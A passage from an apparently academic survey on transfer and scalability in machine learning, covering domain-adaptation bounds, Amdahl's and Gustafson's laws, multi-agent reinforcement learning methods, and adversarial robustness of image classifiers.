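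error on T ≤ error on S + ½d(S, T) + λ.

The error on S is the predictor's error rate in summer.

The term ½d(S, T) measures the distance between the domains. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of predictors in H, between how often the two disagree in summer and how often they disagree in winter. It doesn't depend on the correct answers, so the warehouse can estimate it from parcels with no recorded delivery times. In practice, Ben-David and colleagues approximated the distance by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier did little better than chance, they treated the domains as close.

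The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of summer error and winter error that any one predictor in H achieves. If λ is large, no predictor in H works well in both seasons.

Let h* be the best joint predictor. In winter, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree in winter at most ½d more often than in summer. In summer, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of h in winter is therefore at most its error in summer, plus ½d, plus the errors of h* in both seasons, which sum to λ.

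Suppose H contains the rules of the form "late if the distance exceeds *a* kilometres", and delivery distances are spread evenly from 0 to 100 km in both seasons. Parcels are late beyond 60 km in summer and beyond 40 km in winter. The perfect summer rule misclassifies winter parcels between 40 and 60 km, which are 20% of all winter parcels. The bound gives 0 + 0 + 0.2, which equals the rule's actual winter error.

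Suppose instead that the limit is 60 km in both seasons but all winter parcels travel between 50 and 100 km. A rule with *a* = 62 has an error of 2% in summer and 4% in winter. The best joint predictor makes no errors, but the distance term is 0.5, so the bound on the winter error is 52%. The distance term comes from the pair of rules whose disagreement changes most between the seasons, such as *a* = 50 and *a* = 100, which disagree on half of the summer parcels and all of the winter ones. The bound is therefore much higher than the actual winter error for a rule as close to the best one as *a* = 62.

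The warehouse also cannot measure λ without labelled winter parcels. With enough of them, as Ben-David and colleagues note, it would not need to adapt a summer rule at all. They say the best joint predictor embodies their notion of "adaptability". Adaptability here means that one rule can serve both domains without adjustment.

Most measures of transfer let the learner adjust to the target task. Of Taylor and Stone's five, only jumpstart scores a policy before it has learned anything on that task. Suppose winter reverses every answer, so that parcels that would be late in summer arrive on time and the rest arrive late. Any rule's summer and winter errors then sum to 1, so λ is 1 and the bound excludes no winter error rate. Yet a learner that keeps the summer boundary could discover from a few winter parcels that it only has to swap the two answers. It would have a terrible jumpstart but a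 very short time to threshold. The bound also has no baseline, because it limits the old rule's winter error without comparing it with the error of a rule learned from winter parcels alone.

Ben-David and colleagues also analysed learners that have some labelled target data and train on a weighted mix of source and target examples. Source data reduce random error but bias the learner towards the source domain. Let v be the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of H, and let A combine the distance and λ terms. With more than about v/A² target examples, their error bound is lowest when source data get zero weight, even if the supply of source data is unlimited. For v = 1,601 and A = 0.715, the threshold is about 3,130 target examples.

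They checked the pattern on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target and other products as sources. More distant sources led to more errors, and once there were enough clothing reviews, training on those alone worked best. The data sets were far too small for the bound to give useful numbers, so these experiments support the general shape of the theory but not the figure of 3,130. In Thrun's experiments with pictures, one transfer method had similarly lost its advantage as examples of the shoe accumulated.

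### Scalability: 17 or 95 times faster

In parallel computing, size means the number of processors, and the basic measure is speed-up, the time a job takes on one processor divided by the time it takes on N. In later work, size may mean the number of learning agents or the amount of training computation.

Amdahl (1967) argued that speed-up has a low ceiling. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were for managing data, and these seemed to require one step after another. Even with improvements, Amdahl expected this overhead to limit a machine to between five and seven times the sequential rate. The paper contained no equations, but the argument became a formula known as Amdahl's law. If a share s of the one-processor time is serial, meaning that extra processors cannot shorten it, then

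speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

A simulation might take 60 minutes on one processor, with 3 of those minutes (5%) spent on serial work. On 100 processors, the other 57 minutes shrink to 0.57, so the job takes 3.57 minutes. The speed-up is 16.8, and no number of processors could raise it above 20.

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people with bigger machines run bigger jobs. An engineer with 100 processors uses a finer grid or more time steps, and is still willing to wait an hour. Gustafson therefore held the running time fixed instead of the problem size. To a first approximation, only the parallel part grows with the problem, since loading the program takes about as long as before. With s now the serial share of the time on the parallel machine,

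speed-up = s + (1 − s)N.

In the example, the parallel part grows from 57 minutes of work to 5,700. The 100 processors finish the larger job in 60 minutes, while one processor would need 5,703, so the speed-up is 95.05.

The gap widens with more processors. Schryen (2022), in *Speedup and efficiency of computational parallelization*, treats both laws as special cases of one model, which also covers jobs that grow more slowly than the machine. For the same starting job, the model gives these speed-ups:

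| Growth of the parallel part | 10 processors | 100 processors | 1,000 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Amdahl) | 7 | 17 | 20 |
| In proportion to √N | 9 | 66 | 376 |
| In proportion to N (Gustafson) | 10 | 95 | 950 |

Gustafson reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 for three engineering simulations on 1,024 processors, with serial shares of 0.4% to 0.8%. Amdahl's formula would give only about 110 to 200 for those shares. However, *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (Shi, 1996) showed that the two formulas are the same law with different definitions of the serial share. In the enlarged job above, the 3 serial minutes are 5% of the hour on the parallel machine but only 0.05% of the 5,703 minutes on one processor. Putting 0.05% into Amdahl's formula gives 95 again.

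Shi is right about the algebra, but a buyer still has to decide whether the job will grow. Amdahl's figure applies to a robot that must choose a route within a tenth of a second, because the size of its problem is fixed. Gustafson's is more realistic for a research group that always wants a finer simulation. Even then, the problem may grow by less than the work does, as *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) points out. If the work grows as the cube of the problem's size, a hundredfold increase in work allows a problem only about 4.6 times as large.

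Speed-up also depends on the baseline program. Shi gives the example of a simple sorting method whose work grows as the square of the list's length, so sorting 1,000 items takes about a million comparisons. Ten processors can each sort 100 items with 10,000 comparisons, and one of them can then merge the ten lists with at most 9,000 more. The speed-up appears to be over 50 on ten processors. But one processor could also split the list, sort the parts and merge them with a total of about 109,000 comparisons, and against that baseline the speed-up is less than 6. A weak baseline inflates transfer in the same way, because any earlier experience looks valuable when the learner used for comparison learns very little.

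A program with a high speed-up can still be slow. If one program takes ten hours on one processor and six minutes on 100, its speed-up is a perfect 100. Another that takes ten minutes on one processor and two minutes on 100 has a speed-up of only 5, but it is faster in both cases.

### Hill's challenge

By 1990, computer designers were calling their machines scalable without saying what they meant. Hill (1990), in *What is Scalability?*, tried to define the term rigorously and failed. One attempt required a machine's efficiency, which is speed-up divided by the number of processors, to equal 1 for every algorithm, machine size and problem size. No machine meets this requirement, because many algorithms have a serial part and a problem of fixed size eventually has too little work for all the processors as more are added. If the problem is allowed to grow with the machine, the definition has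 to specify how fast.

Hill's other attempt compared a real machine with an idealised one that has no physical limits on communication, and allowed for the delays that distance and wiring impose. But theorists use several such ideal machines, and on some problems their running times differ by a factor that grows with the number of processors, so a machine could be scalable relative to one ideal but not another. Designers would also have to check every algorithm, which Hill considered too much work.

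Hill concluded that calling a system "scalable" was about as useful as calling it "modern", and challenged the field to define the word rigorously or stop using it to describe systems. Hill saw some value in thinking about very large machines, because it leads researchers to new ideas, but thought that behaviour at enormous sizes mattered little when choosing a design. A simple shared connection may be best for ten processors but hopeless for a thousand. Hill advised engineers building a particular machine to plan for sizes that vary by a factor of perhaps two to four.

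Grama, Gupta and Kumar (1993), in *Isoefficiency*, defined scalability more narrowly, by how fast a problem must grow to keep efficiency constant as processors are added. In their example of adding a list of numbers, four processors have an efficiency of 0.80 with 64 numbers. Eight processors need 192 numbers to match it, and sixteen need 512. Going from four to sixteen processors therefore requires eight times as much work to keep the same efficiency.

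The measure can also distinguish between two ways of doing the same calculation. Grama and colleagues compared two methods of multiplying a matrix by a vector, which split the matrix among N processors either in strips or in squares. To keep efficiency constant, the work must grow as N² with strips but only as N(log N)² with squares. Going from 16 to 64 processors therefore requires 16 times as much work with strips and 9 times as much with squares, so splitting the matrix into squares is more scalable.

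This definition meets part of Hill's challenge because the rate applies to a particular algorithm on a particular machine, at a chosen efficiency, rather than to the machine alone. *Scalability of parallel algorithm-machine combinations* (1994) also defined scalability for such pairs, and noted that the field still had no adequate, commonly accepted definition. Software engineers later had the same problem, and *A framework for modelling and analysis of software systems scalability* (2006) described "general confusion" about the term. Schryen's model distinguishes eleven patterns of scalability, depending on how the serial work, the parallel work and the benefit of extra processors grow.

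## Multi-agent learning since 2002: what happens as the number of agents grows

Amdahl and Gustafson considered extra processors that help with a job, whereas an extra agent in multi-agent learning makes the job bigger, because the other agents have to take its actions into account. Researchers therefore came to call a method scalable if it could cope with a growing number of agents. This concern has since returned with teams of language-model agents.

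Many learning algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. For a team, a is the joint action and s includes the state of every agent. Ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions. If each agent can also be in ten states, a complete table of Q has 50¹⁰ entries, or about 10¹⁷. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the difficulty of learning with many agents "the scalability issue".

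### Two agents are already hard

The number of agents is only part of the difficulty. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) studied teams whose members share a reward but observe different things. They asked whether such a team has a joint policy with an expected return of at least K over a number of steps smaller than the number of states. For any team of two or more, this problem is NEXP-complete. That means it is among the hardest problems in NEXP, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer could settle in exponential time if it always guessed correctly.

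The proof turns an NEXP-complete puzzle, covering an n × n board with tiles when only certain types may lie next to each other, into a task for two agents. The environment picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its square. They lose reward if the two answers could not belong to one valid tiling. Since neither agent knows the other's square, they can avoid all losses only if they have agreed on a valid tiling of the whole board in advance. Writing n in binary is enough to specify the board's size, so 20 digits can describe a board with a trillion squares.

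Therefore, no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time. Unlike many hardness results, this does not depend on an unproven conjecture, because P (the class of problems solvable in polynomial time) is known to differ from NEXP. Most theorists believe that NEXP also differs from EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. If so, the worst cases take more than exponential time. With a single controller, the problem is in P if the controller sees the whole state, and complete for PSPACE, a class within EXP, if it receives partial observations.

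Planning is harder when agents do not share what they observe. A single controller can choose the best action for what it has seen so far. When two robots cannot communicate, the best action for one depends on what the other would do after each sequence of observations it might have made, so a planner has to choose both robots' whole policies together. With two possible observations and two actions, a robot's policy for ten steps must specify an action for each of 1,023 observation histories, which gives about 10³⁰⁸ possible policies per robot.

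The theorem concerns the worst case, so a particular warehouse problem may be much easier to solve. But in the worst case, even finding a joint policy that is guaranteed to be close to the best one is intractable. A method that works for large teams must therefore either exploit structure that the hard cases lack or give up the guarantee.

### Splitting the team's value

One approach builds the team's value out of individual values. If the team's value Q_tot is the sum of a value Q_i for each agent i, every agent can pick the action with its own highest value, and together they will have picked the best joint action. Ten agents then compare 50 actions in total instead of 9,765,625. Value decomposition networks (VDN), introduced in 2017, use such a sum. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, pointed out that a weaker condition is enough. Q_tot must never fall when an individual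 value rises:

∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i.

In QMIX, a neural network computes each Q_i from that agent's own history. A mixing network combines these values into Q_tot. Its weights cannot be negative, which enforces the condition that raising any Q_i never lowers Q_tot. Further networks vary the weights with the global state. After training, each agent needs only its own values to choose actions.

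A small two-agent game shows QMIX's advantage over VDN, which adds up the agents' individual values. One agent first chooses between a safe game, which always pays 7, and a risky game, which pays 8 if both agents choose action B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. A sum cannot represent the risky game's payoffs, because the two matching outcomes would need the same total as the two mixed ones, and here the totals are 8 and 2. After training on random play, VDN valued the best outcome of the risky game at 6.51, so it chose the safe game and earned 7. QMIX learned the correct values and earned 8.

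QMIX still assumes that each agent can rank its own actions without knowing what the others are doing at that moment. For example, two robots might each choose among five jobs. If both lift a heavy crate, they earn 8. If only one tries, it drops the crate and they lose 12. The other four jobs earn nothing. Lifting is a robot's best choice if its partner lifts and its worst choice otherwise, but QMIX has to give it one fixed rank. If both robots explore at random, the function with the smallest squared error that QMIX can represent ranks lifting last, so robots that follow this ranking never earn the 8. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) was an attempt to overcome this restriction.

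Rashid and colleagues tested QMIX on battles in the video game StarCraft II, with one agent per unit. Agents that learned independently never won consistently on any of six maps. VDN did better, but on two maps with mixed unit types it did worse than a hand-written rule that attacks the closest enemy. QMIX did best overall. But when its mixing network could not use the global state, QMIX did only as well as VDN or slightly better on the mixed maps examined. The largest team had nine units, so these experiments provide little evidence about teams of hundreds.

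### Replacing the other agents by their average

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed an approximation from physics. Instead of tracking what every neighbour does, agent j responds to their average action:

Q_j(s, a₁, …, a_N) ≈ (1/N_j) Σ_k Q_j(s, a_j, a_k) ≈ Q_j(s, a_j, ā_j), with ā_j = (1/N_j) Σ_k a_k.

Both sums run over the N_j neighbours k of agent j. The average ā_j gives the share of neighbours taking each action. If six of ten neighbours turn left, three go straight and one stops, the shares for those actions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With five possible actions there are five shares, however many neighbours there are. Ten neighbours then have 9,765,625 possible joint actions but only 1,001 possible sets of shares.

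The formula approximates the influence of the neighbours as a set of separate pairwise effects, then approximates those effects by evaluating Q_j at the average action instead of at each neighbour's action. The neighbours' deviations from the average sum to zero, so their first-order effects cancel. Yang and colleagues bound the second-order effects and argue that these also tend to cancel if the agents are alike and interact locally.

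The average does not show which neighbour did what. A robot can learn from the average that one neighbour in ten is about to stop, but not that it is the one directly in front. *Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explicitly assumes that the agents are "homogeneous and indistinguishable". *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026) makes a similar simplification, assuming that neighbours act independently of each other, given the population's average strategy.

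In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 9, and the team's reward depends on the sum x:

G(x) = x · exp(−(x − 400)²/200²).

With 100 agents, all the methods did well. With 500 and 1,000, four other methods learned nothing, while both mean-field methods found a good allocation within a few iterations.

But adding agents also made rewards harder to get by random choice. The reward is highest when x is about 445. With a hundred agents choosing at random, x averages 450, so they start out almost optimal. With five hundred it averages 2,250 and with a thousand 4,500, and at both values the reward is practically zero. The other methods may have failed because they hardly ever received a reward, rather than because there were more agents. Mean-field Q-learning also beat independent Q-learning in a separate battle game with 64 identical agents on each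 side, and the methods kept the same order with 8, 144 and 256 agents.

### Using only nearby agents

*Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) uses distance to simplify the problem. Its agents are the nodes of a network, such as road links with traffic signals. Each agent's next state depends on its action, its current state and the current states of its direct neighbours. Its reward depends on its own state and action, and the team's reward is the average of all the agents' rewards.

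Influence can then travel only one link per step. An event κ + 1 links away cannot affect an agent's reward until κ + 1 steps later, when the discount factor has reduced that reward to γ^(κ+1) of its value. If an agent ignores everything more than κ links away, its estimate of Q is therefore off by at most

cρ^(κ+1), with ρ = γ and c = r̄/(1 − γ),

where r̄ is the largest possible reward per step. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) proves the same bound for agents whose actions also depend on their direct neighbours' states.

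The bound always holds in this model, but it can be too weak to use. With r̄ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the highest possible return is 10. For κ = 2, the error could be as large as 7.29. Reducing the bound to 1% of the highest return requires κ = 43, which gives a neighbourhood of 3,785 agents on a large square grid. The complexity of learning does not depend on the size of the whole team, but it grows exponentially with the number of agents in the largest neighbourhood.

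The bound is much tighter if each agent's situation soon stops depending on where it started. Qu and colleagues show that if this dependence shrinks by a factor of μ per step, ρ falls to γμ. With μ = 0.5 and the other constants set to 1, the error for κ = 2 is at most 0.33. In a single corridor, a robot and its neighbours up to two links away in each direction make a group of five. If each has 50 combinations of state and action, each robot's table needs 312.5 million entries, whether the corridor has ten robots or ten thousand.

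The assumption fails where distances are short. If every robot is linked to the same charging station, all the robots are within two links of each other, so there are no distant agents to ignore. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) drops discounting and so needs an extra condition on how the agents interact. As the complexity result would suggest, the algorithm is guaranteed only to come close to a policy that small changes would not improve, which may not be the best joint policy.

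### Four quantities called scalability

Evidence that a multi-agent method is scalable may concern any of four quantities:

- Training cost is the computation, data and communication needed to train a team of a given size. Qu and colleagues' result is about this cost.
- Final performance is how well the team does after training at that size. Yang and colleagues measured it with 100, 500 and 1,000 agents.
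- Execution cost is the computation and communication needed for each decision after training. Qu and colleagues' trained agents do not have to communicate at all. In mean-field Q-learning, each agent needs its neighbours' average action at every step. *Hypernetwork-based approach for optimal composition design in partially controlled multi-agent systems* (2025) warns that using the previous step's average can delay the agents' reactions to each other.
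- Performance at a new size is how well a policy trained with n agents does in a team of m.

For the first three, the designer usually trains a new team at each size, so the comparison is between training runs. For the fourth, the designer trains only once, and the team's size changes between training and deployment.

A method can cope with more agents in one respect and fail in another. The time QMIX agents take to choose their actions grows in proportion to the size of the team. However, a standard QMIX policy trained in battles of five against five cannot run in battles of seven against seven, because its network has a fixed number of inputs for the units it observes and one attack action for each enemy.

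### One policy for teams of different sizes

*UPDeT* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) removed this obstacle with a transformer, a neural network that accepts a list of any length. Each entity an agent observes (itself, an ally or an enemy) becomes one item on the list, and the same parameters process every item. The network calculates the value of attacking an enemy from the output for that enemy, and the value of moving from the output for the agent itself. An extra enemy therefore adds an item and an action but no new parameters.

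UPDeT first trained on StarCraft battles of three marines against three, then on battles of five and seven a side. It needed at most a tenth as many steps as a conventional recurrent network transferred in the same way, and a hundredth as many as training from scratch. The comparison with the recurrent network is not quite fair, because that network had to relearn its input and output layers at every new size.

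*ADAPT* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to agents that train without sharing their observations. Each agent learns its own policy, so when the team grows, it is unclear which policy the additional agents should use. At every step, ADAPT scores each trained policy by dividing its highest current value estimate by its highest value estimate at the start of the run. The agent then takes the action from the policy with the highest score.

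The table shows win rates in percent without further training. OPT is another transformer method, which uses centralised training.

| Trained on | Tested on | ADAPT | UPDeT | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines against 3 | 5 against 5 | 47.2 | 39.0 | 15.1 |
| 5 marines against 5 | 7 against 7 | 85.8 | 63.0 | 80.1 |
| 4 predators, 2 prey | 8 predators, 4 prey | 97.7 | 91.2 | 95.1 |
| 4 predators, 2 prey | 20 predators, 20 prey | 66.6 | 42.0 | 83.1 |
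| 4 predators, 2 prey | 4 predators, 6 prey | 75.6 | 33.6 | 32.1 |

ADAPT did better than UPDeT in every row, though the UPDeT figures for marines come from the 2021 paper rather than a new run. When training began with three predators and three prey, however, UPDeT was slightly ahead in one of the six tests. Training performance predicted these results poorly. With four predators and two prey, ADAPT won only 83.2% of its training games, against 92.8% for UPDeT and 99.4% for OPT, yet it beat UPDeT in all six tests and OPT in four. Larger teams also do not always make the test harder, since ADAPT's win rate rose to 97.7% when both sides doubled in size.

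ADAPT's way of choosing actions requires more computation during execution. When seven marines use policies from a team of five, they need 35 network evaluations per step, compared with seven if they all shared one policy.

This kind of test goes by different names, sometimes within the same paper. Zhang and colleagues call it both "structural generalization" and "zero-shot transfer". Hu, Zhu and colleagues write of transfer capability and "strong generalization ability without finetuning", and describe training in battles of 20 against 21 as a test of robustness. In *Decompose a Task into Generalizable Subtasks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran several tests, including one that used policies trained with 8 marines in teams of 25. They describe their method as generalisable and transferable, and its components as scalable. Without further training,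 their method's win rate averaged about 22 points above UPDeT's over eight tests.

Generalisation and transfer are calculated differently. ADAPT won 98.8% of battles with three marines and 47.2% with five. Its generalisation score is 47.2%, with a gap of 51.6 percentage points. Its jumpstart, which measures transfer before any practice, is 47.2 minus the percentage of the same five-marine battles that an untrained team wins. UPDeT's tenfold reduction in training steps is closer to time to threshold, the amount of training needed to reach a set level of performance.

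### A thousand identical agents

A method that works with a very large team may not cope with other changes. Mean-field learning worked with 1,000 agents because they were interchangeable. If forklifts replaced half of a warehouse's robots, a single average of their actions would not show which kind of vehicle was about to turn. According to *Partially Observable Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Attention* (2023), Yang and colleagues' version also assumes that each agent has global information.

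A mean-field network can accept a new team size and still perform badly. In the number game, a team of 100 should learn to choose about 4.4 on average. A team of 1,000 using the same policy would reach a sum of about 4,400 and receive a reward of practically zero. The game has no state to observe, and the average action would be the same as in training, so the agents would have no way to detect that the team had grown.

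Other methods tie a policy to particular positions in the team. When QMIX agents share one network, *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds an identity number to each agent's observations so that the agents can behave differently. A network trained with agents 1 to 8 has not been trained on inputs from agent 9. Qu and colleagues' method has almost the opposite strengths to mean-field learning. Its agents can all be different, and after training they need only local information, but each policy belongs to one node of a given network of agents, so a new node would have no policy.

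In *Transferable Graphical MARL for Real-Time Estimation in Dynamic Wireless Networks*, Chen, NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues (2024) avoided that problem by giving all nodes a policy whose number of parameters does not depend on network size. They proved that such policies transfer between networks, and policies they trained on smaller networks worked well on larger ones. The theory requires statistically identical nodes and networks with a similar structure, so it covers a wireless network that gains devices of the same kind, but not one that gains a central hub.

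## Image classifiers since 2013: whether robustness conflicts with accuracy and transfer

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that almost invisible changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it. They took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changes averaging about 0.0065 made a well-known network label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich".

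Random noise did far less damage than targeted changes. With handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly. Targeted changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Some of the altered digits also fooled networks they were not designed for, with error rates between 2% and 87%. Researchers call this "transferability", although here the word refers to an attack that works on another network, not to learning.

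In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described these inputs as the result of "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" and argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 numbers. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every number by 0.03 in the harmful direction, the total changes by 0.92. Changes of the same size in random directions typically shift the total by less than 0.02, because most of them cancel.

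In research on classifiers, "robust" then commonly came to mean stable under the worst small change to an input. Unlike Huber's robustness, this concerns inputs that arrive after training. A classifier's ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it gets right, and its robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every allowed change, so robust accuracy can never be higher.

### Training against an attacker

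Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this idea into a training objective. Let θ be the network's parameters, x an image, y its correct label, L the loss and S the set of allowed changes δ. The aim is to

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

S usually contains every change that alters each pixel value by at most ε. The objective takes the worst case over changes to each image but averages over images, so a network that fails completely on a rare kind of image can still do well.

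Adversarial training alternates between the two parts of the formula. The attack moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings them back within ε of the original if necessary, and repeats. The algorithm then updates the network on the altered image. With ten attack steps, each update needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. Mądry and colleagues' networks reached robust accuracy of over 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. These figures depend on the attack used in the test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a stronger attack may succeed where others failed, and that mathematical certificates of robustness are rigorous but often conservative.

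### A model in which accuracy rules out robustness

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when training images were scarce, especially with handwritten digits. One might expect such an improvement from Xu and Mannor's theorem that one kind of robustness implies generalisation. With more images, however, the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues also built a simple model to show that a conflict between robustness and accuracy can be unavoidable.

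Suppose a classifier has to tell cats (+1) from dogs (−1). One strong feature equals the correct label 95% of the time and its opposite the other 5%. Each of d weak features is the sum of a small signal, η for cats and −η for dogs, and independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless. But averaging all of them shrinks the noise to 0.01, a third of the signal, and the sign of the average is correct 99.9% of the time.

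An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 moves the weak signal of a cat from 0.03 to −0.03. The average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 does not flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

No classifier can combine the advantages of both. After the attack, a cat with a correct strong feature looks exactly like an ordinary dog with a misleading one. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can afford to be wrong on at most a fifth of the animals with misleading strong features, since these make up only 5% of the total. It must therefore follow the weak features in at least 80% of such cases, and the attacker can exploit this. In general, if ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, where δ is now an error rate, and the strong feature is right with probability p,

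robust accuracy ≤ δp/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the limit is 95% for a classifier with 95% ordinary accuracy, 76% for one with 96%, and 19% for one with 99%. More data would not raise the limit, because it applies even to a classifier designed with full knowledge of the distribution.

### The cost in data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a problem where ordinary and robust accuracy are both possible, but robust accuracy takes more examples. The two classes are clouds of points around centres opposite each other. For example, there might be 10,000 features, with each centre having a value of 1 or −1 in each feature and the points varying around it with standard deviation 5. A classifier can learn from a single example by comparing new points with it. The evidence for the right class then averages 10,000, with a standard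 deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is right well over 99% of the time.

However, this classifier's weights also contain the noise from its one example. An attacker who changes every feature by 0.25 can exploit that noise to reduce the evidence by about 10,200, enough to cancel it. Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n, and here four examples would be enough to restore robust accuracy to over 99%.

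Robustness requires more examples as the number of features d grows. Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow as d^(1/4), which keeps the ordinary problem about equally easy. With 100 million features, one example is still enough for high ordinary accuracy, but averaging needs more than 100 examples to withstand the same attack. They proved that averaging needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, and that no learning algorithm can reduce this number by more than a factor of about log d.

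They suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small for robust learning. Their network fitted its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its accuracy on test images was 47% under attack and about 87% without. Whether robustness requires more training data depends on the kind of data, though. In a second model, where every feature is 1 or −1, rounding each feature before classifying it removed the need for extra data. This may explain why handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly black or white, were easier.

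Some of the extra data can be unlabeled. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust error into ordinary error and a part that measures whether predictions change under attack. Reducing the second part doesn't require labels. But Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that in some simple models, extra data at first widens the gap in ordinary accuracy between robust and standard classifiers.

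### Whether real classes are far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that the conflict is not inherent in real images. They call classes r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, where distance is the largest difference in any one pixel value. If an attacker changes a cat picture by less than r, the result is less than r from the original and more than r from every dog picture. A classifier that picks the class with the nearest possible member therefore gets every picture right, with or without such an attack.

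They then measured the distances in four image collections:

| Collection | Usual attack size ε | Smallest distance between classes in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

Every distance is more than twice the attack size, although Yang and colleagues had to remove a few duplicate or very noisy images from the last two collections. Separation is less common elsewhere. Of the 13 data sets in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021), eight were fully separated. The other five had examples with very similar features but different labels.

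In Tsipras and colleagues' model the classes are not separated, because the noise in the weak features has no limit and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. But a sample from that model would easily pass Yang and colleagues' test. The distance between two examples is their largest difference in any feature, and examples from opposite classes differ by random amounts in 10,000 weak features. In a sample of 50,000, the closest such pair would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, over 30 times the 0.12 that the test requires. Yet no classifier for this model can be both robust and highly accurate, so distances within a data set cannot settle whether robustness conflicts with accuracy.

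Whether accuracy and robustness conflict depends on the distribution behind the data. They conflict if an allowed change can turn a likely picture of one class into a likely picture of another; otherwise, both are possible. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers all possible images, while their measurements cover only actual ones. People hardly notice changes of 0.031, which supports Yang and colleagues' view for ordinary photographs. Tsipras and colleagues had answered that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile features that people ignore.

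Even where a robust and accurate classifier exists, an algorithm has to find it. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that a picture can be far from every other class and still be nearer to one of them than to the known examples of its own class. Yang and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 show how far training methods were from the ideal. TRADES adds a penalty for predictions that change under attack, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training.

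| Training method | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.8 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5 | 43.5 |
| TRADES | 84.5 | 48.6 |
| TRADES with dropout | 84.7 | 52.3 |

On images of house numbers, adding dropout to a version of TRADES raised ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. At least part of the trade-off in earlier experiments therefore came from the training methods.

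Recent theory gives Yang and colleagues some support. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compared the boundary of the best robust classifier with that of the most accurate one. If the classifier can take any shape, the distance between the two boundaries is at most proportional to √ε, where ε is the attack size, or to ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth. Reducing the attack size to a quarter reduces this limit to a half or a quarter, respectively. "Geometric accuracy" refers to the distance between the boundaries, not the share of correct answers.

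The result from Morris and colleagues does not contradict the limit found by Tsipras and colleagues, which applies only when ε is at least 2η. Morris and colleagues hold the problem fixed and describe what happens as ε shrinks. They also assume that the data have smooth enough densities, which excludes a strong feature that is always 1 or −1. Their result for finite data needs at least about (1/ε)^(1.5d) examples. For CIFAR-10 images and ε = 0.031, that number has almost 7,000 digits, so the theorem provides no guarantee for networks trained on real image collections.

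*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle and reports that greater robustness often lowers ordinary accuracy.

### Robust networks on new tasks

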